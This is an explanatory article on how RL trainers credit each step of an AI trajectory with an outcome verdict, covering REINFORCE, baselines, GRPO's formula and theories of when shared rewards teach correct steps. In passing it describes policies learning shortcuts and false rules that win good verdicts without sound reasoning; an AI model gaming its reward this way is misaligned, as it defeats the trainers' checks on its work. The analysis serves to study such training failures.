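# Crediting every step of a trajectory with a human verdict on its outcome

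## What does it mean to credit every step with the verdict on the outcome?

AI systems produce most of their results in stages. An image generator makes a picture by removing noise about twenty times. A language model writes a solution line by line. A software agent runs a command, receives the output and runs another. The whole sequence, from the prompt to the finished result, is a *trajectory*, and each stage is a *step*. The people who train these systems mostly judge the result, not the individual steps. They might judge that one picture is better than another, that an answer is right, or that a program passes its tests. Such a judgment is an *outcome verdict*, and it may come from a person or from a program that stands in for one.

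A model in training is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next step, and it produces better pictures only if those probabilities change. So a training method has to determine how a verdict on the finished picture applies to each step. The crudest way is *uniform credit*, which applies the verdict unchanged to every step. If the picture won its comparison, all twenty rounds of noise removal get credit for the win, including any that made the picture worse.

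### Pictures, solutions and agent runs

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise. At each step, a neural network takes the current noisy picture, the text prompt and the step number and predicts a slightly cleaner picture. The program then picks the next picture at random from those close to that prediction, so each step has a probability that training can raise or lower. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) generated images in 20 such steps and asked people which hands had the wrong shape or which of two pictures fitted the prompt better. People judged only the final images because the middle of the trajectory consists of "noises and semi-finished images", and scoring the earliest of them would be too hard for even an experienced expert. Automatic judges also struggle with early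 steps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that early reconstructions are blurry and unlike anything the usual image evaluators can handle, and the method in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) has to predict a clean picture from the noisy one before it can score anything.

A language model's smallest step is a token, which is a word or piece of a word, but a reader would more naturally count lines of reasoning. The judge usually looks at the final answer, partly because solutions can be long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, puts a grade-school problem at 200 to 800 tokens and 3 to 10 steps, and a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens and 20 to 100 steps. People can read these steps, unlike noise, but they read them slowly. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit,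 Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. This took over 500 hours, or about a quarter of an hour per step, including three rounds of review. These were hard proofs, whereas a line of school arithmetic takes seconds to check.

An agent's trajectory also includes output from its environment. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs software. Each run starts with a written bug report. A step consists of any reasoning the model writes and the one command that follows it, such as listing the files, searching for a function, replacing some lines or running the program. The computer returns the output, and the model chooses its next command based on the history so far. Much of the machine's state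 stays hidden unless a command displays it. A "submit" command ends the run, and the verdict is 1 if the repaired code passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not. By Zhang's figures, runs on such tasks take from 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.

Judging the steps of a run like that is slow even when the question is narrow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours looking through logs of failed runs for the agent and the step that had decided each failure. Where an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same sites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. They remained uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations. *MAADBench* (2026) puts this work at about 27.5 minutes per log. For another benchmark, with four rounds of checking, it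 gives 115 person-minutes per log, or 38 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. Agent logs are awkward as well as long because they mix decisions, delegations, tool calls and replies, often nested inside one another, as *Annotrace* (2026) points out.

Some of this cost is falling. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,794 runs of coding agents to label, with more than 63,000 steps, and judged it too expensive to do by hand alone. They had a language model draft the labels and two people check each draft against the full run. More money can therefore buy step-level judgments for reasoning and agents, but it doesn't make half-denoised pictures any easier for annotators to judge.

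### The credit assignment problem

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, stated the general problem in 1961. A game of chess or checkers involves a vast number of internal decisions but ends in a single win or loss, and the problem is how to divide the credit for a win among those decisions.

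Minsky doubted that credit for an outcome should be split equally among the decisions that led to it, so that each of a million decisions in a game would get a millionth of the credit. He allowed that this works in certain machines whose parts act independently enough of one another, but added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. As a cautionary example, he cited a program by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever one of these programs did its task, its individual instructions became more likely to appear again. The system learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky thought the credit belonged to groups of instructions working together, so rewarding instructions individually missed what had made the program work.

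This seems at odds with modern practice. Golubev and colleagues gave every token in a run of dozens of commands the same score. An earlier round of imitation had raised the share of repair tasks their model solved at the first attempt from 11 to about 20 per cent, and training with uniform credit then raised it to 39 per cent. One difference from Friedberg's program is that Golubev and colleagues started with a large model that could already solve some of the tasks.

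The alternative to judging outcomes is *process supervision*, which means training on judgments of the individual steps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) define the two by their data, which contain a reward for each step under process supervision but only the total reward for the trajectory under outcome supervision.

### From a human choice to a score

Many outcome verdicts are comparisons. A person looks at two pictures and picks one, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each result a score s, and let the probability that a person prefers A to B be

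P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Equal scores give A an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chances. One finds the scores by adjusting them until the formula makes the choices people made as probable as possible.

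When a trajectory leads to the result, the score in the formula can be a sum, as in Yang and colleagues' version, which gives each step its own reward and compares the two totals. The problem is that different step rewards can add up to the same total, and so predict the same choice between the two pictures. A total of 2 over twenty steps might come from 0.1 at each step, or from 2 at a single step and 0 at the other nineteen.

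People cannot supply verdicts as fast as training uses them. For one experiment on matching pictures to prompts, Yang and colleagues had people compare two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts, and did this ten times. Most developers therefore train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from a collection of human choices to score new results. An outcome reward model scores whole trajectories, while a *step reward model*, often called a process reward model in the literature, scores single steps.

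Where a task has a known answer, a checker can replace the human judge. It compares the final answer with the known one, as text or by symbolic algebra, or it runs a set of tests on a program. Checkers are cheap and consistent, but they assess only the final result, not the steps that led to it. Pandit and colleagues stress that a correct answer is necessary for a correct solution but does not guarantee one, because models do reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. A trajectory that reaches the right result through at least one invalid step is a *flawed positive*. A policy may also learn a *shortcut*, a way of earning a good verdict without doing what the verdict was meant to reward.

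### A score, a label and an estimate

Three different practices go under the description "using the outcome to train the steps", and people often confuse them. A small sum is enough to separate them. Suppose a model has to multiply 18 by 15 and writes:

1. 15 is 10 + 5, so the answer is 18 × 10 plus 18 × 5.
2. 18 × 10 = 180.
3. 18 × 5 = 80.
4. Check: 18 × 5 must be half of 180, which is 90. Use 90.
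5. 180 + 90 = 270.

The answer is right, but line 3 is false. The table shows what each practice would assign to each line, using invented figures for a model that gets this sum right half the time.

| Line | Shared score | Copied label | Right answers in ten continuations after this line | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | good | 6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | good | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | good | 1 | −0.5 |
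| 4 | +0.5 | good | 9 | +0.8 |
| 5 | +0.5 | good | 10 (the sum is finished) | +0.1 |

The *shared score* is a multiplier. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the trainer samples several *rollouts*, trajectories drawn from the current policy, and scores each against the average. Here a right answer counts 1 and the average is 0.5, so this rollout gets +0.5. A *policy gradient*, a training rule that makes steps more or less likely in proportion to the score that followed them, then applies that same factor to all five lines, so line 3 becomes more likely along with the rest. In another rollout, where the model carries the 80 forward and answers 260, line 3 becomes less likely, but so do the good lines 1 and 2. *TRACE* (2026) notes that such a score can be used to rank a successful agent run above a failed one, but not to separate the useful tool calls within a run from the redundant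 or harmful ones.

A *copied label* is a statement about the step. *FreePRM* (2025) is a pure example. It labels every step "correct" if the final answer is right and "incorrect" if it is wrong, then trains a step reward model on those labels. Line 3 therefore enters the training data as correct arithmetic. To allow for mislabeled steps, the model can assign part of its probability to a third class, a "buffer" for steps whose correctness the outcome does not settle. The model tended to put everything in the buffer, so the training procedure had to add randomness to prevent this. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the same labels in a method for picking the best of several solutions, and acknowledges that not every step behind a correct answer is a good one. Yang and colleagues assume that every step of a preferred picture is better than its counterpart in the rejected one, which is a copied label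 in the form of a comparison.

Labelling every step with the outcome and weighting every step's update by the outcome can be hard to tell apart in code. Before their main training, Golubev and colleagues collected 6,548 runs that passed the tests and trained the model to imitate them, leaving out only the turns that caused formatting errors. This looks like labelling every remaining turn "good", and at the first update it is also exactly a policy gradient with a score of 1 for passes and 0 for failures. The distinction depends on whether anyone later uses the label as information about the step, as a step reward model does.

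Both practices are uniform credit. The main alternative is to *estimate* each step's contribution, which requires many outcomes per step. One can stop the solution after line 2, have the model finish it ten times, and count the right answers, then do the same after line 3. The *value* of a point is the average outcome if the current policy continues from there, and a step's *advantage* is the change in value across that step. In the example, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at line 3, because most continuations carry the 80 forward, and the check in line 4 raises it to 0.9. The five advantages add up to +0.5, which is the full amount that the shared score gave to each line. Estimating them takes fifty extra continuations for a five-line sum (ten at the start and ten after each line but the last). It takes even more work for an agent, because someone has to restore the files and running processes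 to their earlier state before each new attempt.

An estimate doesn't establish whether a line is true either, because it depends on the model that continues from that line. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how false steps can look good because the model later corrects itself, and sound steps can look bad because it later blunders. If the model always rechecked its products, the estimate would barely drop at line 3, so a reader would still have to check the line itself to find out whether 18 × 5 is 80.

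These practices need different defences. The case for a shared score depends on averages. False products like line 3 should turn up more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so that over many rollouts the pushes down outweigh the pushes up, even if individual rollouts are credited unfairly. A copied label is a claim about a single step, which a mathematician could check, so whoever uses copied labels has to show either that few are false or that the training tolerates the false ones. Estimates depend on having enough continuations, being able to restart from the middle, and using a model whose continuations test the step fairly. Evidence for one practice does not carry over to another. If GRPO improves a model, that doesn't show that the steps in its successful rollouts were correct. Similarly, a count of false lines behind right answers can undermine the case for copied labels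 without showing whether the shared score would have averaged those lines out.

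## Why can giving every step the same score work at all?

In the multiplication example, line 3 was false but got the same +0.5 as the good lines around it. Training with this uniform credit can still improve a model, because the average update raises the average score even when the credit within a single rollout is unfair. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### The gradient of an average score

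Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy produces a trajectory τ with probability p(τ), and the outcome verdict gives that trajectory a score R(τ). Training should raise the average score,

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over every trajectory the policy could produce. The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J rises as each parameter increases, so a small enough move along the gradient raises J. The score of a given trajectory does not depend on the parameters, since a picture is equally good whichever model made it. Only the probabilities change:

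∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because even a page of text has far too many possible versions to list. But calculus gives ∇p = p ∇log p, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces:

∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ],

where E means "the average of". A trainer can estimate an average by sampling some rollouts.

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product. For each step t it contains the probability π(aₜ|sₜ) that the policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the probability that the environment responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out, because they do not contain θ, which leaves

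∇J = E[ R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Each ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that step more likely, and the same R multiplies all of them. Uniform credit therefore follows from the algebra and doesn't assume that the steps contributed equally. The formula holds for denoising steps, tokens and commands, and the trainer doesn't need a model of how the agent's computer works. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this objective and derives the whole line of methods that leads to GRPO.

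The rule is called REINFORCE, a name Williams (1992) gave to a family of such updates in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams studied networks of units that produce random outputs, where every unit receives the same score. For tasks where the score arrives only at the end of an episode, he imagined a separate copy of the network for each time step. Together the copies form one large network, so the proof for units also covers steps in time.

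### How one shared score gives steps different credit

For a given action in a given situation, the average of R over everything that could happen afterwards is the value of the point just after that step. Luck later in the trajectory can raise or lower the score in any one rollout, but on average the step is weighted by what it tends to lead to.

The probabilities of the available actions also have to add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the changes cancel. In symbols, for any situation s,

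E[ ∇log π(a|s) ] = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

A trainer can therefore subtract a *baseline*, any number b that does not depend on the action, from the score without changing the average update, because b's contribution averages to zero. If b is the value of the point just before the step, the score minus b averages to the value after the step minus the value before it, which is the step's advantage. Uniform credit therefore gives the same average update as using each step's true advantage.

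### Two choices, one of which matters

Suppose a task has two steps. At step 1 the policy picks A or B with equal probability, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time after A and 20 per cent after B. At step 2 it picks C or D, again with equal probability, and this choice doesn't affect the result. Success scores 1 and failure 0, and the baseline is the average score, 0.5.

Give each choice one parameter, the log-odds of its first option. At even odds, ∇log π is +0.5 when the policy picks the first option and −0.5 when it picks the second. Multiplying this by the score minus the baseline gives the push from each rollout:

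| Rollout | Chance | Push towards A | Push towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, success | 20% | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A, D, success | 20% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| A, C, failure | 5% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A, D, failure | 5% | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| B, C, success | 5% | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| B, D, success | 5% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, C, failure | 20% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, D, failure | 20% | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The push is towards A in 80 per cent of rollouts and towards B in 20 per cent, so it averages 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15 towards A. The push on C is positive half the time and negative the other half, so it averages zero. But it is wrong in every individual rollout. When the policy picks C and succeeds, for example, C gets credit for a success it did not cause.

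Without the baseline in the same example, failures produce no push and successes produce a push of 0.5 in one direction or the other. The average push towards A is still 0.15, but the typical push on C rises from 0.25 to about 0.35. A trainer would then need twice as many rollouts to reduce the noise on C to the same level as with the baseline.

### Noise grows with length

Averaging over N rollouts divides the noise by √N. After 100 rollouts, the noise on C is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, well below the signal of 0.15. But if the trajectory has 100 irrelevant choices like C, with uncorrelated errors, their combined noise is 0.025 × √100 = 0.25, which is larger than the signal. Reducing it to 0.025 would take 10,000 rollouts. Misattributed credit therefore averages out, but the number of rollouts needed to reach a given noise level grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant steps.

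If every choice had its own parameter, this noise would do little harm. The push towards A would still be 0.15, give or take 0.02, while the other hundred parameters drifted randomly. But in a neural network, the steps share most of their parameters, so noise from irrelevant steps also disturbs the parameters that determine the choice between A and B.

Williams reported that REINFORCE was very slow in general and especially slow with a single score at the end, since it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Updates that are right on average also don't guarantee a good result. For one simple learner with two actions, the average update always favours the better action, but the learner can still settle permanently on the worse one, because a lucky run can make that action so likely that the learner stops trying the other. Williams compared this to a random walk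 that leans one way but can still end up stuck at the wrong end.

This arithmetic overstates the noise in a 30,000-token solution, because most of its tokens are not chosen at even odds. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate each token's contribution to the noise from the probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens. By their measure, a choice between two tokens at 99 to 1 contributes on average about a twenty-fifth as much as a choice at even odds. A policy that starts from a well-trained language model is already nearly certain about much of what it writes, so it has much less noise than a policy choosing at random.

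Noise is still a practical problem. When Li, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the usual group-average baselines, it often improved for hundreds of updates before the gradient surged and the scores collapsed. They traced the surge to high variance in the gradient. They replaced the baseline with an average score that gives more weight to rollouts whose tokens have produced large gradients so far. This kept training stable, and groups of 4 rollouts performed as well as groups of 32, which cut the tokens used by more than 65 per cent. Because the new baseline contains no information about which steps were correct, its success suggests that noise caused the collapses, rather than a systematic error in where the credit went.

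### GRPO's formula

A baseline needs an estimate of the average score. The older standard method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets one from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid that expense by averaging over the rollouts for the same prompt. If a group of G rollouts has scores R₁ to R_G, every token of rollout i gets the advantage

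Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training then maximises, averaged over the group,

(1/lengthᵢ) × Σ min( r Aᵢ, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β × (drift from a reference model).

The sum runs over the tokens of the rollout. The ratio r is a token's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The clip limits r to a narrow band around 1, and the last term penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point.

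*DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on a set of competition problems and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on a grade-school set. Newer work still uses a shared advantage. In *SLIC* (2026), small language models adjust analog circuits over several turns with a simulator, and the basic multi-turn GRPO it describes gives every token in every turn the same advantage.

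The group's mean is almost exactly the baseline used in the derivation, except that it includes the rollout's own score, which depends on the rollout's actions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that including this score only multiplies the advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, compared with a baseline that leaves the rollout out. With groups of 8, the update shrinks by an eighth, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. Other parts of the formula change more than the size of the update.

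### What disturbs the exact result

The derivation averages over rollouts from the current policy. Trainers often make several updates from one batch to save on sampling, and after the first update the rollouts come from an outdated policy. An exact correction would multiply each rollout's score by the product of r over all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had become just 1 per cent more likely, that product would be about 21,000, and this one rollout would dominate the update. GRPO instead uses each token's own r and clips it, so a token in a successful rollout isn't pushed up further once its probability has risen by more than the allowed margin. This keeps the updates under control, but they no longer follow the exact gradient.

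*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents, describes how such a mismatch can arise even when nobody deliberately reuses samples. Short runs finish and update the policy while long runs are still in progress, so the long ones are out of date when they arrive. The agent may also have acted on a shortened history, while training computes the probabilities from the full one. By contrast, *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so every r equals 1 and the clip has no effect.

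Dividing by length disturbs the result in a different way. A correct answer with an advantage of +1 pushes each of its tokens by 0.01 if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so short answers are favoured among correct ones. Among wrong answers, the division favours long ones because extra text dilutes the penalty on each token. The cancellation that makes baselines harmless does not apply here, because the length depends on the actions the policy takes.

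*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested a version of GRPO without the division by length or by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO kept producing longer answers even after its reward had mostly stopped improving. The modified version did not, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. The division by length may therefore cause some of the growth in answers that many people had taken as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divide by length, although PPO's original formula does not.

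The division by the standard deviation changes the balance between questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its effect when the scores are simply right or wrong. If k of G rollouts are right, one question's update at the first step, ignoring the length division and the drift penalty, is

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average gradient of the right rollouts − average gradient of the wrong ones).

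The first factor is the standard deviation. Without the division, it would be the standard deviation squared. In a group of 8, a question with four right answers gets a factor of 0.5 and a question with one right answer gets 0.33. Without the division, they would get 0.25 and 0.11. So the division gives relatively more weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises faster near 0 and 1, instead of the average success rate p.

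If all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44 per cent of groups of 8 on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. It happens less often when each group has more rollouts.

Researchers disagree about whether dividing by the standard deviation is a fault. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats it as a bias, while *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it works as an adaptive step size. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that the normalised advantage is biased for any finite group, although part of that bias is a harmless constant factor that comes from including a rollout's own score.

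Dividing by the spread of scores does the clearest damage when outcomes depend on chance and the model has to give probabilities. The spread then depends on the prediction itself, so the division can favour one prediction over another. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), the division pushed models towards overconfident predictions, while models trained without it stayed well calibrated.

### Does uniform credit leave only two directions to learn in?

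*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states as a theorem that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage if the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The paper concludes that GRPO cannot identify which tokens within a rollout are good. That is true of any single rollout, but over many rollouts A still pulls ahead of B in the example, while C stays level with D.

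Mishra and colleagues also argue that uniform credit narrows what the model can learn from each update, because each rollout contributes only a single number times a single direction to the gradient. They trained Nemotron-4B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 rollouts. Every 50 updates, they stacked the rollouts' contributions as the rows of a matrix and measured its *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the gradient. The effective rank was about 2 for every group size, which they called a collapse.

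For groups of 2, that can't be a collapse, because a matrix with two rows has a rank of at most 2. For groups of 8, the gradient is concentrated, but it isn't clear that uniform credit is the cause. Mishra and colleagues did not train a comparison model with separate credit for each token, and even then the matrix would have one row per rollout, so its maximum rank would be the same. Answers to the same question also tend to be similar, which Mishra and colleagues suggest helps to concentrate the gradient. Models still learned faster with larger groups in their experiments, so the extra rollouts were useful even though the effective rank did not rise.

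### Is GRPO biased over several turns?

Mishra and colleagues make a stronger claim about tasks with several turns and a reward at each. There, they say, GRPO is biased, and the bias grows with every turn. They consider a version of GRPO that gives each turn the total reward of the run, minus the average for the starting prompt. A turn's true advantage would count only the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the value of the situation the agent was in at the time. The difference between the two is

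(rewards earned before this turn) + (value of the current situation − value at the start).

This subtraction is correct, so the shared score is a biased estimate of a particular turn's advantage, but that bias does not carry over to the gradient. The difference is already fixed when the policy chooses its action, so it acts as a baseline, and its product with ∇log π averages to zero. Mishra and colleagues use the same fact earlier in their paper to justify baselines. Shen and colleagues prove it for past rewards, which change the variance of the gradient but not its average.

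Suppose an agent has already earned 3 points and now picks X or Y with equal probability. X earns 1 more point and Y earns nothing. If the trainer counts only future rewards, the gradient's push towards X is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 after X and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 after Y, an average of 0.25. If the trainer counts the total, the push is 4 × 0.5 = 2 after X and 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 after Y, which also averages 0.25. But each push now differs from the average by 1.75 instead of 0.25, so counting the 3 earlier points makes the gradient seven times noisier without changing its average.

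*SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for multi-turn conversations, reaches the same conclusion for a variant of GRPO that counts only current and later rewards. Apart from a constant factor, the variant's average gradient matches the true gradient, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. The main disadvantage in long conversations is variance, because the baseline doesn't depend on the situation the agent has reached.

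In the A/B example, the value is 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, so a fixed baseline of 0.5 is off by 0.3 in both cases. Using the true values as the baseline would cut the typical push on C from 0.25 to 0.2 and leave the average push at zero.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "bias" to mean two different things. Li, Cao and colleagues split a rollout's score, relative to the average, into three parts: the luck that followed a step, the step's own advantage, and the head start the policy already had. When the policy picks A, then C, and succeeds, C's score of +0.5 consists of 0.2 for luck, 0 for C's own advantage and 0.3 for the head start from A. Li, Cao and colleagues call the head start a bias when a trainer compares runs that have reached different situations, but they point out that it has no causal connection to the current action. This is why it cancels out of the average gradient.

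However, the head start will mislead anyone who reads the score as a grade for C, and more rollouts will not remove it if C usually follows A. In a single rollout, even the sign of a score can be wrong. A is the better choice, for example, but it gets −0.5 in the 20 per cent of its rollouts that fail. Estimating the value of each situation would remove the head start, but those estimates can be unreliable too. In *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that estimates from eight continuations often had the wrong sign for early tokens, and that training on such estimates did worse than GRPO with outcome verdicts alone.

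## When does a shared verdict teach the right steps?

On average, uniform credit makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. But a step's advantage depends on what the current policy does afterwards, so a correct step can have a negative one. Suppose a problem takes two steps. After a correct first step, the model solves the problem only 10 per cent of the time, because it usually gets the second step wrong. After a wrong first step, it guesses the answer and is right 20 per cent of the time. The correct step halves the chance of success, so the average update makes it rarer, and more rollouts don't change that. If the model could do the second step 60 per cent of the time, the correct first step would triple the chance of success, and the same training would make it more common.

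### The task-advantage ratio

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) builds a theory around this ratio. It treats reasoning as a series of choices among skills the model already has. A skill (called a task in the paper) is a fixed rule for producing the next token from the text so far, such as adding one column in a long addition. Training doesn't change the skills, only how likely the model is to pick each one at each position. One sequence of skills is correct and always passes the final check, but other sequences may pass some of the time. The trainer samples rollouts until one passes, then makes every choice in it more likely.

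The *task-advantage ratio* of a skill at a given position is

ρ = P(success if the model picks the skill there) / P(success if it picks something else there).

Barzilai and colleagues prove that the average change in the model's preference for the skill is proportional to

P(picked, given success) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The first two factors are never negative, so the direction depends only on whether ρ is above or below 1. The formula has no term for whether the skill is the correct one.

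The formula compares the skill's share of successful rollouts with its share of all rollouts. In the two-step example, suppose the model starts correctly half the time. Of all rollouts, 5 per cent start correctly and succeed, and 10 per cent start wrongly and succeed. The correct step appears in half of all rollouts but only a third of the successful ones, so the push on it is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives the same result, 1/3 × 1/2 × (1 − 2) = −1/6. If the second step instead succeeds 60 per cent of the time after a correct start, ρ is 3, the correct step appears in three quarters of the successes, and the push is +1/4.

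Training can recover from a push in the wrong direction, because rollouts that start correctly also train the second step. If the two choices have separate parameters, the guess still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and training follows the exact average gradient, then the correct first step falls from 50 to about 45 per cent of rollouts while the success rate of the second step rises from 10 to 20 per cent. After that, both rise. But only rollouts that start correctly train the second step. If just one in 1,000 does, the correct start may disappear from the samples before the second step improves.

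### Which problems favour the correct steps?

Barzilai and colleagues also prove when training finds the whole correct sequence. At every position, the correct skill needs a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed margin α above zero, and every other skill needs a ratio below 1. This has to hold for the starting policy and for every policy that is at least as likely to make each correct choice. The number of training iterations needed is then at most a constant times

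(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²,

where S is the number of steps and m is the smaller of two numbers: the failure rate one will accept and the lowest starting probability of any correct choice. Doubling the length of the chain therefore roughly quadruples the bound. A skill that the base model rarely picks is expensive, since cutting m from 10 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the bound by more than 100.

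The margin α depends on the problem. In a parity problem, the model reads a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and has to multiply the bits in a hidden subset. At each bit, it either includes the bit or skips it. A single wrong choice makes the final answer right exactly half the time, so a correct choice helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a model that chooses at random, this gives α = 1/2^(d−1), which is 1/512 for 10 bits and 1/524,288 for 20. The required number of iterations grows exponentially with d, even though half of all rollouts succeed from the start.

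Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning is rarely like this, since a mistake usually lowers the chance of a right answer and a model can often recover from one. In their version of such a problem, each wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by some λ below 1, whatever the other choices were. The ratio is then 1/λ at every position, however long the chain is. If a wrong step halves the chance of success, the correct step has a ratio of 2. A model that is better at recovering from its mistakes gets a weaker signal to avoid them. If it recovers from 90 per cent of them, the ratio is only 1.11.

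The quadratic bound covers only the number of iterations, not the failed rollouts that the trainer discards. Suppose a chain has 50 steps, the model chooses correctly half the time, and each wrong step halves the chance of success. Each step then multiplies the average chance of success by 0.75, so about one rollout in 1.8 million succeeds. Training moves the model in the right direction, but the trainer would need millions of rollouts to get the first few successes.

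Their last construction shows how much the result can depend on the base model. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model adds two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1, which happens half the time. If the model writes 1 with probability p at each position, a first digit of 1 leads to success with probability p, and a first digit of 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for the correct first digit is 2p/(1 − p), which exceeds 1 only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts above 1/3 ends up always succeeding, while one that starts below 1/3 ends up writing 2, 2 every time and succeeding 50 per cent of the time.

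This model never recovers because its second choice cannot depend on its first. Every success with 2, 2 makes the second digit less likely to be 1, even after a correct start. In the earlier two-step example, the second-step skill had its own parameters, so successful guesses did not weaken it. A real language model is between these two cases, since it can read what it has written but uses largely the same parameters for every continuation. Barzilai and colleagues tested their theory in simulations of these toy problems. How to measure the ratio in a real language model is still an open question.

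### The same condition for whole solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar condition for complete chains of reasoning under GRPO. They assume that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. With large groups, sound chains then have a positive advantage on average and unsound chains a negative one, so they conclude that the share of sound chains rises steadily.

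That conclusion needs the assumption to hold throughout training, but the assumption can hold at the start and fail later. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's solutions are sound and succeed 80 per cent of the time. Another 60 per cent are wild guesses that succeed 5 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent apply a false rule that happens to give the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Unsound solutions succeed only 18 per cent of the time on average, so the assumption holds. As training proceeds, sound solutions and the false rule both replace guesses, but training reinforces the false rule more strongly. Once the average success rate passes 80 per cent, sound solutions are below average and training makes them less common.

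Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold, and that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when it doesn't. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and had another model grade its reasoning. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training, but slowly. Even when the model was answering nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, many of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

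### Easy problems make early steps count

A correct step can also have a ratio so close to 1 that training has almost no effect on it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task where this happens. The prompt lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points each, and names a starting point. The model moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain, and it succeeds if that is the end of the chain it started on. At first it is only slightly more likely to move forward than backward, and it sometimes jumps to a different part of the chains.

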